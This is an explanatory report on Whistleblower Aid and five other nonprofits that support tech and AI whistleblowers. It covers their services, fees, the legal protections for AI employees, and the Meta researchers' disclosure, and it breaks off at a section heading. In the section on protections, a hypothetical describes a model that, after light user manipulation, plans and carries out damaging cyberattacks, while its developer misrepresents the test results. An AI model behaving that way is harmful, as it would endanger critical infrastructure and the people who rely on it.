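# Whistleblower Aid and the other organizations that support tech and AI whistleblowers

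## What Whistleblower Aid is, and the groups around it

Whistleblower Aid is a nonprofit law office in Washington, D.C., that represents people in government and private companies who report wrongdoing by their employers. John Tye, a former State Department official, and Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer, founded it in 2017 to serve federal employees. It is now better known for its clients from technology companies, including Frances Haugen of Facebook and Peiter Zatko of Twitter. Five other nonprofits do related work for people in tech and AI: the Government Accountability Project, The Signals Network, Psst.org, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). The oldest dates from the 1970s and the newest from 2024, and not all are law offices.

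### What a support organization adds

The Government Accountability Project defines a whistleblower as someone who discloses what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste of money, abuse of authority by officials, or a "substantial and specific danger" to the environment or to people's health and safety. Much of the difficulty for AI employees concerns the last category, which doesn't require that a law was broken.

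In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI's founder Karl Koch divided the channels for a whistleblower's report, or disclosure, into internal (such as a manager), external (such as a regulator) and public (usually the press). Most people start internally. Koch recalled figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, showing that more than 70 percent of those who came to it had first raised the matter at work. An internal complaint can already bring retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit, so whistleblowers need advice earlier than many people suppose.

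An insider (a current or former employee or contractor with inside knowledge) could hire a private lawyer, and attorney-client privilege would keep their confidential conversations about legal advice out of court proceedings. But many whistleblower lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the government recovers, typically 15 to 30 percent according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*. That arrangement suits a clear fraud against the government or a clear breach of securities law, but not a case that ends without a fine, and AIWI estimates that a fight over retaliation commonly costs $20,000 to $200,000 in legal fees. A journalist charges nothing and can reach a large audience, but attorney-client privilege doesn't cover conversations with a reporter, and newspapers don't cover a source's living expenses after the source is fired.

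A support organization is a nonprofit that tries to fill these gaps. Depending on the group, it may provide a lawyer pro bono (free to the client) or pay for one from a defense fund, and it may help with living costs, security, therapy or finding a new job. It cannot help everyone who asks. When Whistleblower Aid opened, Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, said in Government Executive's *New Whistleblower Group Offers Legal Alternative to Leaking* (2017) that he welcomed it because the existing nonprofits could only make a point through high-profile cases. He added that the newcomers still had to prove themselves trustworthy, since "the pond is inhabited by many sharks."

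### A law office that will not help with leaks

Whistleblower Aid grew out of Tye's own case. Tye ran the State Department's work on internet freedom when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), published the agency's surveillance documents in 2013. In a classified briefing on the response, Tye learned how much surveillance rested on Executive Order 12333, a Reagan-era order that widened the intelligence agencies' powers. Press coverage had mostly ignored the order. Tye went public about it in 2014 without leaking anything, in a newspaper article that the authorities had screened. The legal bill was $13,000. "But I was lucky," Tye said in Washingtonian's *This Former Whistleblower Is Offering Free Legal Help to Officials* (2017). Tye was a lawyer by training, had contacts at the American Civil Liberties Union, and had the money to pay Zaid, who handled the case.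 Whistleblower Aid was meant for people with none of those advantages.

Whistleblower Aid opened on September 18, 2017, with advertisements across Washington's Metro and billboard trucks circling the White House and the headquarters of the CIA and the NSA. The founders said they had about ten staff and had raised more than $100,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *New group offers leakers free attorneys, financial help if they’re fired* (2017). Much of the early money came from Tye, who by September 2019 had spent an inheritance worth about $1.5 million on the office and was working there unpaid, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Wake of MIT-Epstein News, ‘Whistleblower Aid’ Sees Uptick in Informants* (2019). Only one other person, the lawyer Kyle Gardiner, worked there full time.

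"We are not WikiLeaks," Tye said in Federal News Network's *New whistleblower non-profit looks to raise protections, lower barriers to legal resources*. Tye defines whistleblowing as reporting and exposing lawbreaking by the government, and leaking as giving classified information to someone who has no authority to receive it. A person can do either without the other. The office will not help with leaking because it can send the client to prison, and the founders modified SecureDrop, the anonymous messaging system they used for first contact, to filter out classified documents. If a client has classified information, the lawyers can still take the complaint to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or to Congress, challenge the classification, or submit a statement for government review and sue if the reviewers block it.

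WikiLeaks called the new office a "honey trap." Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer who had represented Snowden, raised a more serious objection, telling the Washington Examiner that no meaningful and effective official channels exist in national security. Whistleblower Aid's history offers evidence on both sides. Zaid and Andrew Bakaj, now its chief legal counsel, represented the intelligence officer whose complaint through official channels led to President Trump's first impeachment, and it is hard to name a leak that had a greater effect. But in February 2026, Whistleblower Aid (2026) wrote to lawyers for the Director of National Intelligence that their agency had spent nearly eight months without settling how to handle another client's highly classified complaint. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted Tye as saying that senior officials who would never consider leaking were bringing their disclosures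 to the office, which may be Tye's best argument for the lawful route.

### From federal agencies to technology companies

The founders advertised to civil servants, contractors and soldiers, but soon took on a wider range of clients. In 2019 Tye represented Signe Swenson, a former MIT Media Lab fundraiser who told a New Yorker reporter about the lab's financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein. She was the office's first client from a university or nonprofit. Haugen became a client in 2021 and Zatko in 2022. AIWI, which keeps a directory of help for AI employees, reports in *Whistleblower Aid* that roughly half of Whistleblower Aid's cases now involve technology.

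That estimate deserves some caution. It is probably not recent, since the same profile still uses a name that AIWI has since dropped, and the office's recent public work leans heavily toward government. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Whistleblower Aid publicized clients from the intelligence agencies, the immigration service, the housing department and the Justice Department. Its technology news from the same months included a statement on two court verdicts against Meta, Facebook's parent company. Press releases are a poor count of cases, since some clients never go public, but they suggest that national security and federal employment remain central to the office's work, and that an AI employee would be joining a mixed group of clients.

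Libby Liu, formerly president of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, has been chief executive since April 2021. Bakaj, a former intelligence officer who held oversight posts at the Defense Department and the CIA, leads the legal work and also runs a private firm, Compass Rose Legal Group, according to Just Security's *Andrew P. Bakaj*. Naomi Seligman, whose background is in political communications, is chief strategy officer. Zaid keeps the title of founding legal partner, and Gardiner was still on the Whistleblower Aid team page in November 2025. AIWI does not name Tye among the leaders. The lawyers are licensed in the District of Columbia, Maryland, New York and Connecticut, but not in California, where many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters. A claim under California law may well require co-counsel, a lawyer from another office who represents the same client alongside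 them.

Whistleblower Aid is small for its reputation. Its revenue fell from $3.7 million in 2022, the year after Haugen's disclosures, to about $1.3 million in 2023, according to tax filings in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Whistleblower Aid*.

### The other five groups

The Government Accountability Project, the oldest of these groups, was set up in 1977 by the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank. Its own attorneys have represented government and corporate whistleblowers ever since, and its staff press Congress and the media to act on what clients disclose. It has twice defeated subpoenas in federal court that would have forced it to reveal names.

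Journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers founded The Signals Network in 2017, the same year Whistleblower Aid was founded, with the French entrepreneur Gilles Raymond as founding chairman. It supports people who have taken public-interest information to the press, and focuses particularly on large technology companies. Its advice to the whistleblower is independent of the journalist, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *The Signals Network (International)*. It is more a broad support service than a law office, although AIWI lists free legal counsel among its services.

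Psst.org began in September 2024. Its founders are Jennifer Gibson, a human rights lawyer, Amber Scorah, a writer who helps people tell their stories, and Rebecca Petras, who builds nonprofits. They wanted to solve what Gibson, in an interview with TIME, called the "first mover problem," in which several colleagues may share a worry but never find out because nobody wants to speak up first. To address this, Psst offers the Psst Safe, an encrypted deposit box that can hold an insider's concern until someone else submits a similar one. Psst's in-house lawyers advise clients directly.

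AIWI is the only one of the six with roots in Germany. Koch, a former management consultant and software entrepreneur, began the research for it in early 2024 and spoke with some insiders and about 170 AI governance researchers. AIWI, first called OAISIS, is now a project of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a long-established German support group, and is led by Koch and Maximilian Nebl. Its Third Opinion service helps insiders work out whether a concern is well founded by putting their questions to independent experts without sharing confidential details. AIWI is not a law office, so it refers those who need a lawyer to other groups.

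LASST is a legal advocacy group founded in 2024 by Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years of experience. It works on catastrophic risk from AI and biotechnology, and whistleblowing is one part of that work. It runs a defense fund for people who report on the safety of AI systems, and its attorneys also give free, privileged advice, according to AIWI's *LASST*. The fund may no longer be active. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked it inactive in April 2026, but AIWI still listed it as open to applicants in July, so an insider would need to confirm its status before relying on it.

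The field is small, and people move between its organizations. Before co-founding Psst, Gibson was legal director of The Signals Network, where she supported Mark MacGann, the source of the Uber Files, and Daniel Motaung, who exposed conditions in content moderation for Meta. She became Psst's executive director in February 2026, as Psst announced in *Tech Whistleblower Support Organization Psst.org Appoints Jennifer Gibson as Executive Director* (2026). Scorah came from Lioness, another whistleblower group that she had co-founded, according to AIWI's *Psst*. Kosmas Zittel, managing director of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, is also on AIWI's team.

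### When the danger breaks no law

Three existing protections matter most to an AI employee in the United States. California Labor Code section 1102.5 forbids employers in every industry in the state from retaliating against an employee who tells a government agency or a superior about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, sets rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, and so adds to the violations an employee can report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now safely tell the authorities that a developer has failed to report a critical safety incident. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. The SEC's federal whistleblower program also pays a reward of 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects.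 *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) puts its awards since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion, and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards in fiscal 2026 were more than double those of the year before. But the SEC enforces securities law, so an engineer who is worried about a model has to present the concern as a securities violation, such as deceiving investors.

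Bullock and Arnold give an example of a disclosure that the law might not protect. A routine test shows that a company's new model, with a little manipulation by the user, will plan and execute cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company, in a hurry to match its rivals, adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but beforehand it is highly uncertain that anyone has broken the law, and an employee who took the results to the government might have no remedy if the company fired them. Federal employees, who were Whistleblower Aid's original clients, already have a legal protection that most AI employees lack when they report substantial and specific dangers.

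Bullock and Arnold wrote before SB 53 passed, and the same employee would be only slightly better protected today. The statute, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Tens of millions of dollars in damage falls well short of that. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. LawAI reads this as excluding any attack that a human directs, whatever its size. The employee would have a stronger case over the misrepresented test results, since SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but would still have to argue that the risk was catastrophic.

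Protection also depends on who is speaking. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation, and a court may have to decide whom that phrase covers. AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior, but an amendment removed contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, tested GPT-4 as an outsider. Labenz thought OpenAI's testing was too thin and its early safety measures were ineffective, told the company's board, and was dropped from the testing program for it. Labenz was not an employee and alleged no crime, so neither California law would clearly have helped.

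AI companies have lobbied against whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, The Information reported in January 2026. A law that protected every disclosure of any fear would indeed let a disgruntled engineer take secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold would therefore protect only reports of substantial and specific dangers, and only when they go to the government or to superiors within the company, as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from 2025, proposes. That seems a fair compromise, but insiders would have to judge in advance whether a danger is specific enough to count, which is a lot to ask of them. According to Labenz, roughly half of the AI company employees who answered an AIWI survey lacked confidence that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and more than 90 percent could not name a single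 organization that supports whistleblowers.

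## Choosing an organization: services, costs and the cases each takes

AIWI keeps two lists for insiders who don't know whom to contact. Its *Contact Hub* profiles support organizations in the United States and Europe, including their fees and the cases they take. Its guide to defense funds, last updated in November 2025, covers the three that make grants to AI insiders: LASST, Psst and The Signals Network. The table combines both lists with what the organizations publish about themselves.

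| | Whistleblower Aid | Government Accountability Project | The Signals Network | Psst | AIWI | LASST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal help | Own lawyers and a network | Own lawyers | Own lawyers and referrals | Own lawyers and referrals | Referrals only | Legal advice and referrals |
| Cost to client | Free, except a small share of any SEC award | Greatly reduced rates; free for unemployed clients without resources | Free | Free | Free | Free |
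| Grants | None | No fund in AIWI's guide | Legal costs, short-term living costs, security, therapy | Legal costs, living costs, security, therapy | None | Legal costs only |
| First contact | Can be anonymous | Confidential | Can be anonymous | Can be anonymous | Can be anonymous | Can be anonymous |
| Attorney-client privilege | Yes, even if the office declines the case | Yes, including for applicants | Yes, for legal advice | Yes, for legal advice | No | Yes |
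| Bar admissions, or area covered | D.C., Maryland, New York, Connecticut | US cases | New York | California, New York, D.C. | Not a law office | US legal issues |
| Media help | In-house | In-house | In-house and network | In-house | None | None |
| AI expertise | Through AIWI | Through AIWI | Through AIWI | Focus on tech; more through AIWI | Finds experts for each question | AI law and policy |
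| Date of information | Undated, about 2025 | Undated | Grants November 2025; rest about 2025 | Grants November 2025; rest undated | Undated | November 2025; a directory marked the fund inactive in April 2026 |

A group with lawyers on staff may not take a case to court itself. Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project represent clients themselves. The Signals Network often finds outside lawyers instead, and has secured free counsel for 70 percent of its clients, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network*. Psst advised Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, and then helped Baig find an employment lawyer to sue Meta at no personal cost, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Psst's California license gives it an advantage over Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network for many AI employees.

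The Government Accountability Project is the only one of the six that may bill an ordinary client. It works free for people who are unemployed and without resources, but only until they find another job. If a retaliation claim reaches litigation, it asks clients to contribute to the costs according to their means, and they can usually recover the money if they win or settle. A well-paid engineer would therefore probably pay something there but nothing at Whistleblower Aid.

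AIWI says most support organizations have no in-house AI experts, and it offers to supply them. LASST's AI expertise is mainly legal. Its staff follow court rulings on matters such as whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, according to its fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*.

The groups also ask for different things in a first message. Whistleblower Aid asks for a chronological account with dates, the names of anyone the insider has already told, and details of any retaliation. According to AIWI, LASST wants only a very general description, with nothing that might breach a duty of confidentiality to the employer. Psst and The Signals Network ask people not to attach documents, and the Government Accountability Project doesn't accept them until it has reviewed the request.

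### What Whistleblower Aid offers, and to whom

AIWI lists nearly all of Whistleblower Aid's services as in-house: legal work, evidence handling, security, media, psychological support and help after a case ends. The Signals Network and Psst send clients to outside therapists. A Whistleblower Aid client can get most of what they need from one organization, under one set of confidentiality rules.

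The exception is financial support, which AIWI says Whistleblower Aid doesn't give. This explains why the office is missing from the guide to defense funds. An older version of Whistleblower Aid's *Our Services*, which still advertised help for people reporting misconduct in the 2020 election, said the office hoped to provide temporary rent or mortgage support in some cases. It didn't promise that support, and clients can't count on it now.

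Whistleblower Aid charges clients only if they win an SEC award. AIWI calls the fee a "small contingency" but gives no percentage, so a client should ask for the figure before signing a retainer, the contract that makes the organization their lawyer.

It is harder to establish which cases Whistleblower Aid will take. AIWI says it accepts cases with "no clear law-breaking but with significant public interest," but lists cases with "no suspected law-breaking" as out of scope. The two statements are compatible if an insider must suspect a violation but need not prove one. Whistleblower Aid itself says in *SecureDrop* that a complaint should include a claim of "waste, fraud, abuse or illegality." This is broader than lawbreaking, since waste and abuse needn't be crimes, but it leaves out danger to the public, which the Government Accountability Project includes in its definition of whistleblowing.

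An AI employee whose only complaint is that a model is dangerous may therefore not fit Whistleblower Aid's description. They could still ask, since AIWI also recommends Whistleblower Aid to people with evidence of threats to public safety. Psst is a more obvious choice. According to AIWI, it has significant experience with concerns that are "perhaps not illegal" but that the public or a regulator should know about. Psst puts almost everything in AI in that category. However, it is a poor choice for anything classified, as The Signals Network is for national security cases. Whistleblower Aid specializes in both kinds of case.

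First contact with Whistleblower Aid can be anonymous, through SecureDrop, but its lawyers need proof of identity before they can represent anyone. Whistleblower Aid generally tells people within two weeks if it is turning them down, and deletes their messages 30 days later.

### How many people get help

The Signals Network publishes the most detailed caseload figures, but they seem to conflict with AIWI's. AIWI says a third of The Signals Network's roughly 40 cases in the past year were in tech. The network's own report, *Whistleblowers & AI* (2026), gives a 2025 share of only 11 percent for tech and AI, compared with 26 percent for government.

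The figures probably differ because they come from different years. The group supported 40 people in 2024, according to The Signals Network's *2024 in review*, and 79 in 2025. A third of 40 is about 13 people, and 11 percent of 79 is about nine. So tech cases probably fell slightly while cases from other sectors more than doubled. The two organizations may also define a tech case differently, but the change of year accounts for most of the gap.

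Demand has grown much faster than the group's capacity. Requests rose from 151 in 2024 to 556 in 2025, according to The Signals Network's *2025* (2026), and the share it supported fell from about one in four to about one in seven. The Signals Network's *This is a wake up call* (2026) reports another 220 requests in the first three months of 2026. Some requests were presumably never suitable, but an insider will probably have to compete for help. The group has a good record on anonymity, with 78 of its 79 cases in 2025 staying out of public view, according to The Signals Network's *Impact Report 2025* (2026).

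### How the Psst Safe matches concerns

The Psst Safe is a website where insiders can describe a concern, preferably from a personal device without work software. They can send the description to Psst's lawyers immediately, store it privately with a date stamp, or leave it encrypted until someone else reports something similar.

Depositors who wait for a match can tag their deposit with the name of their organization, their department and the type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. If the tags on two deposits match, a lawyer decrypts both descriptions to check that they concern the same problem, then contacts each depositor to discuss the legal options. Neither depositor learns who the other is or what the other wrote, and the information stays confidential until the depositors decide otherwise.

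Psst asks people who want to be contacted, either immediately or after a match, to confirm that they are seeking legal advice, because attorney-client privilege depends on that purpose. Someone who only stores a private note doesn't confirm this, and probably has a weaker claim to privilege in a later dispute.

Matching works only if several people from the same workplace use the Safe, and so far few have. Gibson told GIJN that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of the Safe, and that the Safe had produced at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, Gibson said. For now, the Safe is mainly a secure way to reach one. Psst aims to reply within three business days, according to Psst's *Safe*.

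Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built prototypes for an automated version, which it describes in *Identity verification and collective safety with Psst*. The software encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and spreads them across independent servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough reports with the same company and issue tags have arrived. Depositors currently have to trust Psst's lawyers not to open a report early, but this design would prevent the lawyers from doing so.

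The lab also worked on ways to verify that a depositor works at the company. Without this check, an employer could plant a false report and learn from Psst's reply that a real employee had complained, even without learning the employee's name. In one prototype, the user sends a harmless message, such as a grocery list with a hidden code, from a work email address. The email's cryptographic signature confirms where it came from.

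### How Third Opinion works

Third Opinion is for people who aren't yet sure that they have anything to report. AIWI's *Third Opinion* sets out the procedure:

1. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that could identify them or their employer.
2. They submit it through an anonymous form that they can reach only over Tor, a network that hides a user's location. AIWI stores no email addresses, so the insider has to log back in every day or two to look for a reply.
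3. AIWI's staff hold an anonymous call with the insider to refine the question and discuss who should answer it. The insider can suggest experts, and can refuse to let anyone see the question whose identity they don't know.
4. AIWI approaches experts with no meaningful ties to the employer. They must accept confidentiality terms before they receive the question.
5. AIWI passes on the answers, which may take several weeks, and relays any follow-up questions.
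6. The insider decides what to do next, and can ask for an introduction to a support organization. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI gives the example of Tom, a fictional employee whose company doesn't publish the results of its model tests. Tom's first question, "Should my lab publish their model evals?", would get a vague answer, so AIWI helps him ask what should determine whether a lab publishes, and what other leading labs have done. Experts can answer these questions without knowing which company Tom works for, and he can apply their answers to facts only an insider knows. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it can find an expert, or that the expert will be right.

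AIWI also suggests that insiders disguise their writing style by rewriting the question with a language model that runs on their own computer. An online chatbot would be a bad substitute. Dave Jochnowitz, a whistleblower lawyer, warned in an interview with The Signals Network that clients who enter sensitive information into AI tools may face legal repercussions.

The rule against confidential details is there because AIWI is not a law office and conversations with it aren't privileged, so what an insider tells its staff could come out in later legal proceedings. AIWI gives the same warning to people who only want to know which organization to contact. Deleting old messages leaves less for a court to obtain, but it doesn't make the conversations privileged. If a question makes no sense without confidential details, the insider should first find a lawyer, who can then consult a technical expert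 under privilege.

### Three invented cases

The people in these cases are invented, but the rules are the ones that the organizations and AIWI have published.

A finance manager at an AI company has internal records showing that executives told investors a model had passed safety tests it had failed. Whistleblower Aid is a strong choice here, because the manager can allege fraud and it handles SEC claims. The SEC accepts anonymous tips only through a lawyer and pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, according to Zuckerman Law's *Why Hire an SEC Whistleblower Lawyer*. If the agency collected $20 million, the award would be between $2 million and $6 million, less Whistleblower Aid's share. A private lawyer might also take a case this clear for a contingency fee, so the manager could compare percentages. The SEC is likely to be interested. The corporate law firm Debevoise wrote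 in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (March 2026) that regulators were still giving priority to AI-related conduct, even though enforcement had slowed.

A test engineer notices that nobody is following up on reports of dangerous behavior in a new model. The engineer doesn't know whether another team has dealt with them, and can't name a law that the company has broken. Third Opinion could find out, for free, when it is acceptable to release a model with such reports unresolved. But if only a few people could have asked that question, it might identify the engineer, who would be safer going straight to a Psst lawyer. The engineer could also leave a tagged deposit in the Safe and wait for a match, but the Safe has so few deposits that there might never be one, and waiting would be a poor choice if the release were close.

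A researcher in the United States reported a safety problem at an AI company and was fired. The researcher now owes $120,000 in legal bills and needs $60,000 for living costs.

| | $120,000 in legal bills | $60,000 in living costs |
|---|---|---|
| LASST | Can pay, and prefers to pay after the client has incurred the cost | Cannot pay |
| The Signals Network | Can pay, but prefers to fund future costs | Can pay in the short term |
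| Psst | Can pay, with limits on fees for outside lawyers | Can pay |
| Whistleblower Aid | No grant, but free representation from now on if it takes the case | No grant |
| Government Accountability Project | No fund in AIWI's guide, but free representation while the client is unemployed and without resources | No fund in AIWI's guide |

In principle, LASST could cover the whole legal bill, and The Signals Network or Psst could cover the living costs. LASST doesn't require whistleblowers to prove financial need. AIWI's *Psst.org* reports that Psst assesses each applicant's finances. AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* reports that The Signals Network does too, and that it can process an application in one or two days. The researcher's existing lawyer should contact the organizations, because this helps to protect privilege.

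The researcher would probably not get the full $180,000. Each of the three funds decides how much to give, and if LASST's fund is inactive, the whole sum would have to come from two small organizations. Psst describes its fund as small, and The Signals Network's whole annual budget is about $1 million, according to a presentation by its executive director, Halgand-Mishra (2025). A grant of $180,000 would take nearly a fifth of that budget. Free representation from the Government Accountability Project or Whistleblower Aid might be worth more to the researcher than a partial grant, because it would stop the legal bills from growing.

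### Why AIWI suggests starting with one organization

AIWI generally recommends approaching one organization first, mainly because a case is safer when fewer people know about it. A group that can't help will refer the insider elsewhere if the insider consents. A single contact can also arrange for several funds to share the costs, which is easier than the insider negotiating with each fund.

AIWI makes an exception for urgent cases, and the fired researcher's case may qualify. The Government Accountability Project warns that some legal claims must be filed within 30 days, and it doesn't track deadlines for applicants it is still considering. Two refusals in a row, each after a two-week wait, would use up almost all of that time. The researcher should contact several organizations at once and tell each about the others.

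## How a case is shared among lawyers, support groups and journalists

Whistleblower Aid's best-documented partner is Katz Banks Kumin, a private law firm in Washington. They worked together on Zatko's case and are now working together for two researchers whom Meta dismissed in 2026. Whistleblower Aid's cooperation with the other five groups is much harder to document. AIWI's profile of Whistleblower Aid lists no joint case with The Signals Network, Psst or the Government Accountability Project.

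### Referral

The clearest record of Whistleblower Aid passing inquiries to outside lawyers is its page *Report Misconduct in United Kingdom & Ireland*. The page names Matthew Jury, a London solicitor, as the reviewer of every inquiry from the United Kingdom, and Matthew Kenny, a Dublin solicitor, as the reviewer of those from Ireland. They could advise on local law, while Whistleblower Aid limited itself to international law. The page still calls Tye the chief executive, so it is at least five years old, and the arrangement may have changed.

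A California engineer may also need a local lawyer, but AIWI's profile doesn't name a partner firm there. An insider has good reason to ask early who else will read the inquiry, because in Britain and Ireland a lawyer at a second firm saw it from the start.

Even a short conversation with the right lawyer can be enough to help a whistleblower make a report. Kate Kenny, who studies whistleblowing at the University of Galway, gives the example of Erika Cheung in GIJN's *Why Whistleblowers Need Allies Like Lawyers and Journalists to Expose Corruption*. Cheung, a recent graduate who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, couldn't afford a lawyer and had signed a nondisclosure agreement. A lawyer she knew through a friend explained that she could lawfully report to the federal agency that regulates laboratories if she concentrated on how the company broke testing rules, and she did so by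 email.

### Outside technical experts

AIWI describes Whistleblower Aid as "aligned to integrate" the independent experts of AIWI's Third Opinion service into AI cases. That describes an intention, and AIWI doesn't name a case in which Whistleblower Aid has used them. The lack of a named case is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because lawyers who consult an expert under privilege have little reason to publicize it.

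Whistleblower Aid's best-known technology clients probably needed less outside help than most. Zatko had run security at Twitter, and the Meta researchers were specialists in the products they reported on.

Whistleblower Aid has no publicly known client from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. Its known clients from Meta, which also builds advanced AI models, reported on social media and virtual reality.

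Insiders at AI companies have mostly gone to reporters. AIWI has summarized 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, including six about OpenAI and five about xAI. In most of them, the concern became public mainly through the press. Some of those insiders may have had lawyers who haven't been publicly named, so Whistleblower Aid may still have been involved.

### Two law offices for one client

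Zatko's complaint concerned Twitter's security, privacy and infrastructure. Whistleblower Aid and Katz Banks Kumin, as co-counsel, submitted it in 2022 to the SEC, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several congressional committees, according to AIWI. The SEC could look at what Twitter had told investors, and the FTC at what the company had promised users about their data. AIWI doesn't say how the co-counsel divided the work.

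Zatko may have had support from a group besides Whistleblower Aid. AIWI says in its guide to defense funds that the groups it lists, LASST, Psst and The Signals Network, have supported well-known whistleblowers including Zatko, Mark MacGann and Daniel Motaung. AIWI doesn't say which group helped Zatko, or how. The most likely explanation is that The Signals Network gave him some support, since it supported MacGann and Motaung, and LASST and Psst didn't exist in 2022. But AIWI may be counting work that someone did before joining one of the groups, and the guide is too vague to show that any of them worked with Whistleblower Aid on his case.

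The division of work is much clearer for the two Meta researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge. Whistleblower Aid represents them in their whistleblowing, including their help with congressional investigations, while Katz Banks Kumin handles their employment at Meta and their dismissal. Their lawyers explained this in a letter of July 1, 2026, to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Debra Katz signed it for Katz Banks Kumin, and Bakaj and Gardiner signed for Whistleblower Aid. Grassley (2026), the committee's chairman, attached the letter to his own letter to Meta three weeks later.

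This arrangement lets one office keep working with Congress while the other prepares an employment claim. The two jobs still overlap, because the letter cites the dismissals as a reason for the committee to investigate Meta further. The letter doesn't say who pays Katz Banks Kumin, and private co-counsel might not offer a client the same terms as Whistleblower Aid.

### How Haugen reached the press and Congress

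AIWI credits Whistleblower Aid with helping Haugen release Facebook's documents, arranging congressional hearings, and coordinating coverage with The Wall Street Journal and CBS's 60 Minutes. Kenny credits the newspaper coverage more to Haugen and Jeff Horwitz, the Journal reporter she chose. "I auditioned Jeff for a while," Haugen later said. She explained that he was less sensationalistic than others she could have picked. Horwitz was central to planning when and how the articles would appear, and working with him gave Haugen control over how her story was told.

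The two accounts are compatible, since a reporter can plan a series with a source while the source's lawyers deal with regulators, Congress and other media. But together they suggest that Whistleblower Aid's media work added to Haugen's existing relationship with a reporter, which depended heavily on her own judgment of that reporter.

According to The Signals Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* (2024), Haugen gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and the SEC, then testified to legislators in the United States and Europe. The report calls for stronger legal protection for people who disclose to the media, which helps explain why a lawyer would want a regulator to receive the same documents as a newspaper.

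The Government Accountability Project also combines legal work with a media campaign, an approach it calls "information matchmaking." Kenny describes how the organization's Dana Gold supported Dawn Wooten, a nurse who reported medical misconduct at an immigration detention center. Gold worked with other activists, enlisted civil society groups and politicians, and helped place articles in The Guardian and The New York Times. Within a year, the Department of Homeland Security ordered an end to the center's contract, citing what Wooten and some of the detained women had revealed.

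### The Meta researchers' disclosure

DeFriez and Sevedge joined Meta in 2022 as user experience researchers. DeFriez worked mainly on virtual reality, and Sevedge on wearable devices. According to their lawyers, they repeatedly told managers that the company was suppressing research into risks to its users, especially children. Managers opposed them, and the company told them to avoid research that could expose it to liability under the law protecting the online privacy of children under 13.

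On May 14, 2025, DeFriez, Sevedge and four former Meta employees submitted a disclosure to Congress with a large collection of internal documents. According to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025), all six were its clients, and the disclosure also went to the SEC and the FTC. DeFriez and Sevedge gave their statements under the names "Charlie" and "Delta" because they still worked at Meta.

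The six alleged that Meta had deleted or doctored research showing that children, some 10 or younger, encountered grooming, sexual harassment and violence in VR and other products. When one of them told a manager they were uneasy about instructions to avoid research that might produce such evidence, the manager told them to "swallow that ick." The six also described Project Salsa, an internal effort to lower the minimum age for Meta's VR platforms from 13 to 10.

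The Washington Post published the allegations on September 8, 2025. The next day two of the former employees, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under their own names before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Whistleblower Aid's press release, also dated September 8, quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal as looking forward to "next week's hearing." The senator's office had evidently prepared the statement the week before, so Whistleblower Aid and the Senate were planning the publicity together, and the Post's timing was probably deliberate too.

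Meta's spokesperson, Dani Lever, told the Post that the claims relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative." Lever also said that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had produced research on youth safety. Both witnesses rejected this in written answers to the subcommittee. Savage wrote that Meta had not been truthful (*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, 2025), and Sattizahn called its responses "dishonest, at best" (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025).

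Senators from both parties then demanded Meta's internal research on the safety and number of users under 13, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). DeFriez and Sevedge kept giving information anonymously to congressional staff.

### How Meta could have identified them

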